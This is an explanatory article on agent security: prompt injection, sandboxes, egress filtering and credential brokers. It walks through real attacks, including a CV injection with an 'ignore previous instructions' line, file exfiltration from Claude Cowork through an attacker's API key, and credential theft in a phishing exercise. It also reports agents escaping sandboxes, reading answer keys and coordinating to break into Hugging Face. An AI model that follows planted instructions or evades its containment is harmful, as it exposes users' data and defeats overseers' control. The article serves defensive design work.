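# Separating data access from model access in AI agents

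## AI agents, sandboxes and the idea of separating the model from the data

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model outputs. People use agents to answer email, book travel, pay bills and write software. Most of this work requires access to private data, such as a mailbox or a company's source code, and much of it also involves reading text from strangers and sending messages to the outside world. An agent that does all three can pass private data to someone who has no right to it, which security engineers call exfiltration.

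Separating data access from model access means dividing an agent's powers among several components, so that the model never has all of them at once. Designs for doing this vary a good deal, but they all rely on the fact that a language model cannot open a file or send a message by itself.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find a supplier's invoice and put its due date in the calendar. The program sends the model this request, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call containing the name of a mail-search function and the words to search for. The program logs in to the mail server with the user's credentials, runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the context, which is all the text the model receives when choosing its next step. The program then queries the model again, and the model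 requests a calendar entry. The program creates the entry, and the model writes a message to the user.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each new query includes the conversation history, so an email that the program fetched at step two is still in the model's input at step twenty, unless the program has since shortened that history.

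Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a structured request, and a program outside the model carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model receives a description of the tool and the result, but not the tool's code. It therefore needs no password or network connection of its own. When a tool reads a mailbox, the model sees only the text that the program copies into its context. It can affect the outside world only through the tool calls that the program runs.

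Checks can therefore run only before private text enters the context and before a tool call takes effect. Who can install them depends on where the tool runs. The developer's own application runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers run a few, including web search, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they have run.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a model reads so that the model will follow them. The injection is direct if the instructions are in the user's own message, and indirect if they are in a web page, email or file that the agent fetches while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A firm instructs a model to score whether each CV meets its requirements, and one candidate hides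 a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction instead of as data to assess.

The attack works because the model receives everything in its context as one sequence of text. Conventional programs take different inputs through separate interfaces, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. An agent instead keeps the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email in a single context, separated by textual markers.

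Developers try to make models respect the markers by training them to follow user text as commands and treat tool output as information. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports measurements in which that boundary fails, because models recognise a passage's role by features that are not secure. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary.

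Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written one inserts a visitor's input directly into the query. Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in September 2022, illustrated the flaw with a login form. The attacker types a username that closes the quotation mark early and continues with a command to delete the table of users, and the database runs the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately. The database determines the query's structure before it processes the value, so the value cannot become a command, whatever characters it contains.

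Willison hoped at the time for a language model that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters in the same way. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain the obstacle in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a high-privilege component that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but if they cannot repair this one, they have to assume that anyone whose text the agent reads may gain the use of its tools,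 and limit the damage with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

Training has still made the attack much harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and 5–6% of the time when given 100 attempts and adapting as they went. These rates are low, but they only describe the model's tendencies and don't limit what it can do.

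### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, lets the agent read files but confines writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, launched inside a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that can access only the folders on the real machine that the user has chosen to share. Other sandboxes filter egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, against a list of approved destinations.

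Engineers built sandboxes to contain code. Buggy or malicious code might delete files, read another customer's data or take over the host, and a sandbox keeps the damage inside a known boundary. Anthropic found the standard isolation layers dependable across its products and traced its more serious failures to components it had written itself.

A sandbox allows or blocks access by location, such as a folder or network address, regardless of any instructions in the documents the model reads. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software teams, gives the example of a connector that fetches bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. Running the connector in a container protects the computer from flaws in the connector, but a bug report written by an attacker still enters the model's context.

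The sandbox may not cover every tool, either. Bolin points out that in Codex it applies only to the built-in tool for running shell commands. Tools from MCP servers (programs that offer functions to a model through a shared protocol) have to enforce their own restrictions. An agent that cannot reach the network from its shell may therefore still be able to reach it through a mail tool.

### Attackers, users and the model itself

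Anthropic sorts agent risks by where the harmful action originates. One source is external attackers, who get in through tools, files or the network, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

The user can also be the source of harm, through malice, carelessness or being deceived. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt. Defences inside the model offered little protection because they take the user's wishes as their reference point, and the user had supplied the instructions.

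A model can also misbehave by taking a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. One model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding workarounds that no one thought to forbid.

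A filter that scans incoming documents for planted instructions protects only against outside attackers. A limit on access also protects against a deceived employee or a model that does more than it was asked, because it works regardless of why the agent attempts something. If a password never enters the sandbox, it cannot be sent out from there.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

Separation means that the component that reasons should not also hold standing access to the data and to the channels through which data can leave. An agent that can never read a file or send a message is of little use, so it can still do both, but only through another component that holds the access and approves or refuses each request.

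That component has a name from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, and they were no help against a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

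- The monitor must be tamperproof.
- The system must invoke it on every access.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson then judged a mainframe of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, by that standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write anything outside that area, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could not itself count as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify, and penetration teams had already broken its security.

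In an agent, the monitor naturally sits between the model's request and the execution of the tool call. Narisetty and colleagues treat most of the recent defences as such monitors and use Anderson's requirements to classify their failures. For instance, a leak through a path the monitor never checks violates the requirement that it be invoked on every access. The size requirement counts against using a second language model as the monitor, because nobody can analyse one exhaustively. An attacker can also inject instructions into the second model.

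The companion idea of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The page of design principles, reproduced in Levchenko's university lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), also includes a rule that access should be denied by default. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a system that lists only what is forbidden lets something through unseen. Saltzer and Schroeder also used the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it, which is very close to what people now want from an agent.

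In practice, least privilege often means splitting a job. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a programmer with a bug whose fix may be on a public forum. One session reads the private code and writes a list of questions. A fresh session, with web search but no access to the code, looks for answers. The programmer reads what passes between the sessions, and a last session applies the findings. David C reports a more general rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Some stricter designs automate a version of this by attaching labels to data.

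### How AgentDojo measures a defence

Most of the figures for these designs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four workplaces, with mailboxes, accounts and files that the agent reads and changes through 74 tools. The test cases pair each of the 97 user tasks with every attacker goal from the same workplace.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
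|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The benchmark puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will look during the user's task. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

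Attack success is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Tasks completed is the share of tasks in which the agent does what the user asked, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. Both measures are needed because an agent that refused every request would get the best possible attack success score, zero, while completing no tasks.

In an early experiment, the most effective simple attack was a message telling the model to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. When the message used the correct names for the model and the user, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. One defence had the model choose its tools before reading any untrusted text, so an agent asked to summarise email would have no tool for sending it. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5% without reducing completion of ordinary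 tasks. But the defence breaks down when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of cases, or when the agent has to read something before it can know which tool to use next.

AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short, averaging about three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026), a later and harder benchmark, so they seldom test that kind of dependence. The suite has also grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so percentages from different years may not refer to the same cases. A more serious limitation, which Narisetty and colleagues stress, is that most published results use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. A low score on those is better evidence about known attacks than about an attacker who has studied the defence.

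## Why a sandbox fails to protect data the agent can read and send

A sandbox can fail to protect private data in two ways. In a breakout, code inside the sandbox exploits a flaw in the boundary to reach a file or network address that the designers meant to block. In a permitted-route leak, the agent sends the data out over a connection that the designers left open on purpose. Engineers may be able to patch the flaw behind a breakout, but a permitted-route leak may involve no sandbox flaw to patch, because the agent uses only the access it needs for its job.

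### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination of powers that makes such a leak possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- some way of communicating externally that could carry the data to the attacker

The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the external communication gets that data to the attacker. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. None of them is a defect, and people often install a tool to get one of them. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open the user's private code and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

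External communication is the hardest of the three to identify. Any tool that makes a web request can send data in the address it requests. For example, an agent can load an image with stolen text in its address, and the attacker's server logs the text. A link works too, if the user clicks on it. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a theft through a bug tracker that automatically imported support requests from the public. An attacker submitted a request asking for any text that looked like a login token. When a user asked an agent to go through the tickets, the agent read the attacker's hidden instructions to post the tokens it found as a public comment on the ticket. A sandbox that allows the agent to use the bug tracker would not block that comment.

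Willison lists seventeen products in which researchers found this kind of vulnerability between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Someone who builds an agent from several companies' tools can't rely on a vendor to do this, because no vendor controls the whole combination. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, because an instruction can be phrased in unlimited ways and a 95% detection rate is not good enough in web security.

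### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. A new session starts with a fresh context, without any text that an attacker planted in the old one.

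Properties B and C in Meta's rule are broader than their counterparts in the trifecta, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. For example, an agent that reads a planted email and then deletes the user's calendar has leaked nothing, but it has used all three of Meta's properties.

Meta gives a hypothetical design for each permitted pair. A travel assistant with A and B searches the web and holds the user's personal details. A person confirms each booking, and the assistant cannot visit web addresses it composed, so it cannot hide data in an image's address. A research assistant with A and C can browse anywhere and fill in forms, but its browser runs in a sandbox with none of the user's logins. A coding agent with B and C can change a company's live systems, but it reads only material filtered by author.

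An agent may also change pairs partway through a session if the order is safe. It can browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate at that point. Its context may contain planted instructions by then, but they can't make it send private data, because it never has both the data and the ability to communicate at the same time. An agent that read the private data first and browsed afterwards would not have this protection.

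Meta does not present the rule as sufficient. A user may confirm a warning without reading it, and an agent that follows the rule can still pass on an attacker's misinformation in its answer. The rule also suits some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, because stopping to ask a person would defeat the purpose of running them there.

### An email assistant with one power removed

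Suppose an assistant reads a user's new mail, looks up older messages for context and sends replies. An attacker sends the user an email that tells the assistant to forward any password-reset emails to a certain address and then delete them. A sandbox has to let the assistant connect to the mail server, and the theft requires no other connection. Preventing the theft therefore has to involve removing one of the assistant's three abilities, all of which are useful to the user.

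| Power removed | What the assistant can still do | Theft this stops | Work this ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read mail from approved senders only | The attacker's message never reaches the model | Handling enquiries from new customers and invoices from new suppliers |
| Private data | Read the new message, but not the rest of the mailbox | The planted instruction finds no old mail to forward | Finding an earlier invoice, or replying in the light of past correspondence |
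| External communication | Write drafts, or send to approved recipients only | The assistant cannot send mail to the attacker's address | Answering new correspondents unattended |

None of these restrictions fully protects the user. A list of approved senders checks only which account sent a message, so if an approved colleague forwards a stranger's email, the assistant still reads the stranger's text. An assistant with no access to the mailbox still sees the new message, which may be confidential, and can still send mail in the user's name. Meta mentions that an attacker might also want to send phishing messages to the user's friends.

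Restricting who the agent can write to seems the easiest option for most people, but it is easy to overlook that a message can leak data even when it goes only to an approved recipient. In May 2026 Willison described a Microsoft agent whose messages could include images hosted on outside websites. When the user opened such a message, the user's software requested the image, and the request could carry data to an attacker, including links that download files from the user's OneDrive without a login. A rule that lets the agent write only to its owner would not have stopped this.

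### How Claude Cowork sent files to an approved address

Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that could connect only to a short list of approved domains. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January that the list was meant to help prevent data theft. The list included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models and services, because Cowork could not function without it. A program identifies itself to the API with a key, a secret string tied to a customer's account.

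Two days after Cowork's release, a security firm published a demonstration of how to get files out. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the attack as follows:

1. A user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential real-estate documents.
2. The user uploads a file found online that poses as a "skill", a set of instructions for a type of task. Further instructions are hidden in it in tiny white text, along with the attacker's API key.
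3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the documents with the skill, and Claude reads the hidden text.
4. Claude runs a command that uploads the largest available document to Anthropic's file-storage service under the attacker's key.
5. The document appears in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can question Claude about its contents.

Cowork never asked the user for approval, and the stolen document contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test that began with a malicious guide for software developers, Opus 4.5, which is harder to fool, uploaded customer records. PromptArmor gave no success rate, so the demonstrations show that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

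Anthropic later said, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The filter correctly compared the destination with the list. But every Anthropic customer uses the same domain, so uploads to the attacker's account and the user's account had the same destination.

Anthropic had thought of the list of approved domains as places Claude could safely talk to. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function that anyone can reach at that address. Approving the domain so that Cowork could query a model also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

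The same reasoning applies to other entries that look harmless. Sandboxes for coding agents often allow access to package registries, public libraries where programmers can download ready-made code and upload their own. Willison (2026) recounts a security evaluation in which Claude opened an account on PyPI, the main registry for Python, and published a malicious package there. He also describes an attack on ChatGPT accounts in which the web page accepted scripts from only a few domains. One was YouTube, which had a function that returned script supplied by the attacker. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

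Anthropic had received a warning about its own API months earlier. *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (Embrace The Red, October 2025), describes the same route out of the code-running feature in Claude's chat product. The default network setting, "Package managers only", had Anthropic's API as the first entry on its list of allowed destinations. Rehberger's demonstration stole the user's most recent chat, and the route could carry up to 30 megabytes per upload. He reported it on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue, outside the scope of its programme for security flaws. Five days later, Anthropic said that this had been a mistake.

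A company's response to such a report depends partly on whether it sees the problem as a model obeying planted text, which calls for better training, or as an open upload route, which calls for a narrower connection. Rehberger proposed narrowing the connection so that the sandbox lets Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork does much the same, using a proxy that rejects any key except the one issued to that session.

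### When the user brings the attack in

All three parts of the trifecta were present in the phishing exercise at Anthropic, where Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials. The employee had pasted in the untrusted content, so it did not come from a web page or a tool. An authorship filter like the one in Meta's coding example would have missed it if it counted whatever the employee typed as the employee's own words. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

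Egress controls would have blocked the upload, and a file boundary could have kept the credentials out of reach. An ordinary sandbox works very well here because the job the employee thought they were running needed neither the credentials file nor the attacker's address. The job in the Cowork case, by contrast, needed both the folder and the domain.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Even a firm that studies these attacks had trouble telling which of its agents were exposed to untrusted content.

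### When the boundary breaks

The best-known breakout so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to find and exploit flaws in software. The test environment, which OpenAI (2026) described as "highly isolated", had network access only to an internal proxy that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents needed a usable computer on which they could install packages, and an internal service was meant to provide these without the sandboxes contacting public registries directly. OpenAI wrote that the controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

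The proxy was the only connection the designers had left open, and it had internet access so that it could fetch the packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in it and used it to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days around the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how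 the test was scored.

According to METR, leaving messages required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The incident therefore involved a leak through a permitted route as well as a breakout. Information passed between supposedly separate sandboxes through a service they were all allowed to use, and a flaw in that service then gave them internet access. METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account, and it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

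OpenAI had run the evaluation without many of the safeguards in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. The company also found that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. These findings suggest that the same models are much less dangerous in ordinary use, though the flaw in the proxy would have existed either way. OpenAI has since built network controls designed so that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet.

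Sometimes the boundary is missing. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. According to Willison, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner. Claude got into the systems by basic means such as weak passwords.

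Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than most, but some are easier to escape than others. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester blamed the amount of software exposed to attack, including ordinary features such as a display. A reader posted a further passage from the test under Schneier's article. In it, the agent froze the computer but did not escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine designed to expose as little as possible. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time.

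Vercel, a cloud company, uses Firecracker for its agent sandbox. When it announced a $1 million prize for breaking the sandbox, Vercel pointed out that an agent can escape without crossing the virtual machine's boundary if the designers overlooked a single network path. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that can check the page and type of request as well as the domain, which partly addresses the Cowork problem.

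In October 2026 the security startup AIR announced that it had found such a path in Vercel's network filter. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that an agent could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass data along. The sandbox never communicated with the attacker's server itself, so its filter detected only an approved destination. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel needed time to develop a patch. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. The case is hard to classify because the filter has a real flaw to fix, but from inside the sandbox the behavior looks just like a leak through a permitted route.

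### Whether a better sandbox would be enough

Some security specialists think the OpenAI incident is better evidence about OpenAI than about sandboxes. Thomas Ptacek argued, in a comment Willison quoted the day after OpenAI's disclosure, that a freely available model from 2025 could escape this way in most networks if someone built the right hacking tools around it. He thinks the incident surprises only people who assume OpenAI's sandboxes are more secure.

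*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) offers some support for this. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts that a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing about it. When the package server crashed in July, the company rebuilt it without patching a weeks-old flaw in its operating system. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents chained together flaws nobody had known about. Quicker reactions would probably have limited the damage, but OpenAI could not have patched flaws before finding them.

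However, Ptacek's argument doesn't apply to the Cowork leak. Cowork's virtual machine was sound, and a stronger one would also have allowed the upload, because it went to an approved address.

Rehberger and Willison, who are both very worried about prompt injection, also recommend sandboxes. In August 2026 Rehberger found a way past Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model approves actions it judges to be safe, and he reported that it worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Rehberger advised running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their outbound network access, monitoring them, and keeping home directories, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and cloud credentials away from them. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026)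 endorsed this as the only safe way to run agents that an attacker might target.

This advice is compatible with the trifecta. Keeping keys and home directories away from the agent removes most of the private data, and restricting egress removes most of the external communication. A coding agent can often still do its job under both restrictions, since it works on one project and needs only a few outside services. An email assistant might not be able to, since it has to read private mail and send messages.

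A sandbox with restricted egress limits what data the agent can read during a task and who could receive data through any function the agent can use at a permitted address. It doesn't control which of that data goes to which of those recipients, so a successful prompt injection can send any of the data to any of them.

For a coding agent set up as Rehberger advises, R is one project's source code and W is whoever can see what it uploads to a few services. For Cowork, R was the folder the user had shared. Its designers in effect assumed W was Anthropic, but it was anyone with an Anthropic account. For the email assistant, R is the whole mailbox and W is everyone with an email address, and a sandbox that lets the assistant do its job reduces neither.

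Willison quotes Green's observation that agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behaviour through a shared package cache. Green adds that email, Slack or shared documents could let people's personal agents influence one another in the same way. An office agent needs those connections to do its work.

A sandbox still protects everything outside R, which for Cowork includes unshared folders and the user's passwords. It can also limit damage within a shared folder, which Cowork can open as read-only or with deletion switched off. But Anthropic notes that Claude can reach beyond the shared folder once the user adds connectors to other services. For practical reasons, Anthropic has also moved locally installed connectors out of the virtual machine, so they run like any other software on the user's computer. The virtual machine still confines the code Claude runs, but it doesn't limit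 what those connectors can read or send.

Isolation can also make a theft harder to notice. The monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve its event logs afterwards. Even a complete log may be of little help if the data leaves by a permitted route. Anthropic says that when a planted instruction gets the agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised API call.

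## Keeping credentials and network connections outside the agent

Rehberger advises keeping keys away from an agent, but most useful services require a key. A credential broker lets the agent use these services without having the keys. It is a trusted process outside the sandbox that holds the real keys and uses them on the agent's behalf.

### How a broker swaps in the key

The software company Deno launched Deno Sandbox in February 2026 to run code written by language models in small virtual machines. Suppose a developer wants code in one of these sandboxes to call OpenAI's API:

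1. When creating the sandbox, the developer gives Deno the real key and a list of hosts that may receive it, in this case only OpenAI's API server.
2. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally contain the key contains a placeholder, a long meaningless string.
3. Code in the sandbox sends a request with the placeholder where the key should be.
4. A proxy outside the virtual machine intercepts the request and compares its destination with the list.
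5. If the destination is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

A planted instruction can still make the agent send the variable to an attacker, but the attacker gets only the placeholder, which no service accepts.

In Deno, the list of hosts that may receive the key is separate from the list of hosts that the sandbox may contact. According to Deno's documentation, outbound access is unrestricted until the developer sets the second list. If the developer sets only the first, the key is protected, but the agent can still send any file in the sandbox to any host.

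According to Dubey (2026), in *Cloudflare Acquires Deno*, Deno announced in October 2026 that it was joining the internet company Cloudflare, and the platform that hosts the sandbox will close six months after the announcement. But the technique is common elsewhere. In Docker's version, the proxy identifies which service a request is for and writes the login header, and the sandbox contains only a dummy value. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare agents, introduced after an audit found keys in startup scripts and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Each agent sends its requests to a helper program running beside it, which adds the key and limits the size and rate of requests.

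Storing credentials in a password vault isn't enough to keep them from the agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that if a program fetches a key from the vault and copies it into the sandbox, any code the agent writes can read it. OpenAI's arrangement leaves one key readable inside the sandbox, but that key can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes how to test a broker from inside the sandbox. The probes search the environment variables and 12 files where programs usually keep credentials. They also query the addresses from which cloud machines obtain their own identity, because that identity might give access to the same data without a key from the broker. They then call three services that echo back what they receive, which would expose a key that the broker had attached to a request to the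 wrong destination.

An approved service that echoes its input is harder to deal with. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) pointed out that if such a service repeats the key, for example in an error message, the response brings the real key into the sandbox. The commenter thought most API providers had learned to prevent this after years of finding keys in their logs.

### Checking the request as well as the destination

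Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the host name but not the request. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, gives the example that installing a package and stealing data both look like an encrypted connection to an IP address when viewed as network connections. The host name isn't fully reliable, because the program in the sandbox supplies it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that code can sometimes name an approved host and reach a different one.

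Brokers usually decrypt the traffic, because a proxy can't add a key to a request it can't read. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy decrypts each request, checks or changes it, and encrypts it again before sending it to the server. Cloudflare (2026) generates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the authority's private key outside the sandbox.

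Some programs ignore proxy settings, including the standard web-request function in Node.js. A proxy is therefore a reference monitor in Anderson's sense only if all traffic leaving the sandbox must go through it. *AgentBouncer* blocks every outside connection except the one to its proxy, so a program that ignores the settings fails to connect.

Once the proxy can read requests, its rules can be much narrower than a list of domains. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under strict security settings, uses a fixed list of 205 approved domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. The training environment in *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead allows only requests that match its rules for the host, the path (the part of the address after the host name) and the type of request.

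Someone still has to know what each network connection makes available. *Avalon-M1* gives the example of coding tasks in Go, where the agent works on an old version of a public project. Go's public package server supplies any later version of the same project, so an agent that can reach it to install packages may also be able to download the finished solution.

Decrypting the traffic lets the proxy read everything the agent sends, including passwords and private documents. *Connection Escrow* (2026) tries to avoid this by copying the text from the agent's process just before encryption and holding the encrypted message until a checker has scored the copy. If the system cannot read the text, it blocks the message.

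### Anthropic's fix for Cowork

Cowork's original proxy let PromptArmor's upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic then added a proxy that reads requests to its API and checks whose credential they carry. Each virtual machine gets its own token for the session, with narrower permissions than the user's login, and the proxy passes only requests with that token. An upload using the attacker's key now fails, even though the destination is approved and the key is valid. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, since data might have leaked that way too.

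Anthropic's servers could not have made this check because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program. The attacker's upload would look like a customer storing a file in their own account. It was a theft only because it came from somebody else's virtual machine, and that information is lost by the time the request reaches the server. Anthropic therefore put the proxy inside the virtual machine.

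A proxy on the user's computer could have the same information if each sandbox connected to it separately. *Aegis OS* (2026), a runtime for coding agents, ties each connection to one agent's identity and requires a random token from each sandbox, so that one agent can't pose as another. A proxy outside the virtual machine would probably also be harder to tamper with. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if Claude gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system.

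Some services let their customers check where a request came from. For example, Microsoft says the owner of an Amazon cloud account can write rules that distinguish requests made through Amazon's own MCP server from direct ones. Such rules protect the owner's account, so they wouldn't have helped in the Cowork attack, where the files went to the attacker's account.

### Where the agent loop runs

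The agent loop is a program, and designers must decide whether to run it inside or outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction, or a user tired of approving requests, can lead that process to run a command without restrictions.

Cowork's users are mostly office workers who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic first put the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine. No process outside could lift the restrictions, so an attacker couldn't get around them by manipulating one. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault.

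Anthropic then moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on any code Claude runs. That seems right for the code, but the loop is again a process outside the virtual machine, and the protection depends on it having no way to run the model's commands there.

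*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) applies the same split to agents from several makers. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or an agent called Pi runs on the user's Mac as usual and sends its commands to a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders the user has chosen and has no network access by default. An optional proxy allows selected hosts and adds keys to requests, much as Deno's does. The command that starts Pi turns off its built-in tools, which would otherwise act directly on the Mac.

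Willison decided against running the agent inside the sandbox, partly because an agent there can modify itself or its immediate surroundings. He also finds a boundary easier to audit when it contains only the commands. He is particularly interested in small models that run on a user's own computer. These make more mistakes and are easier to fool than the best models, so they have a greater need for protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

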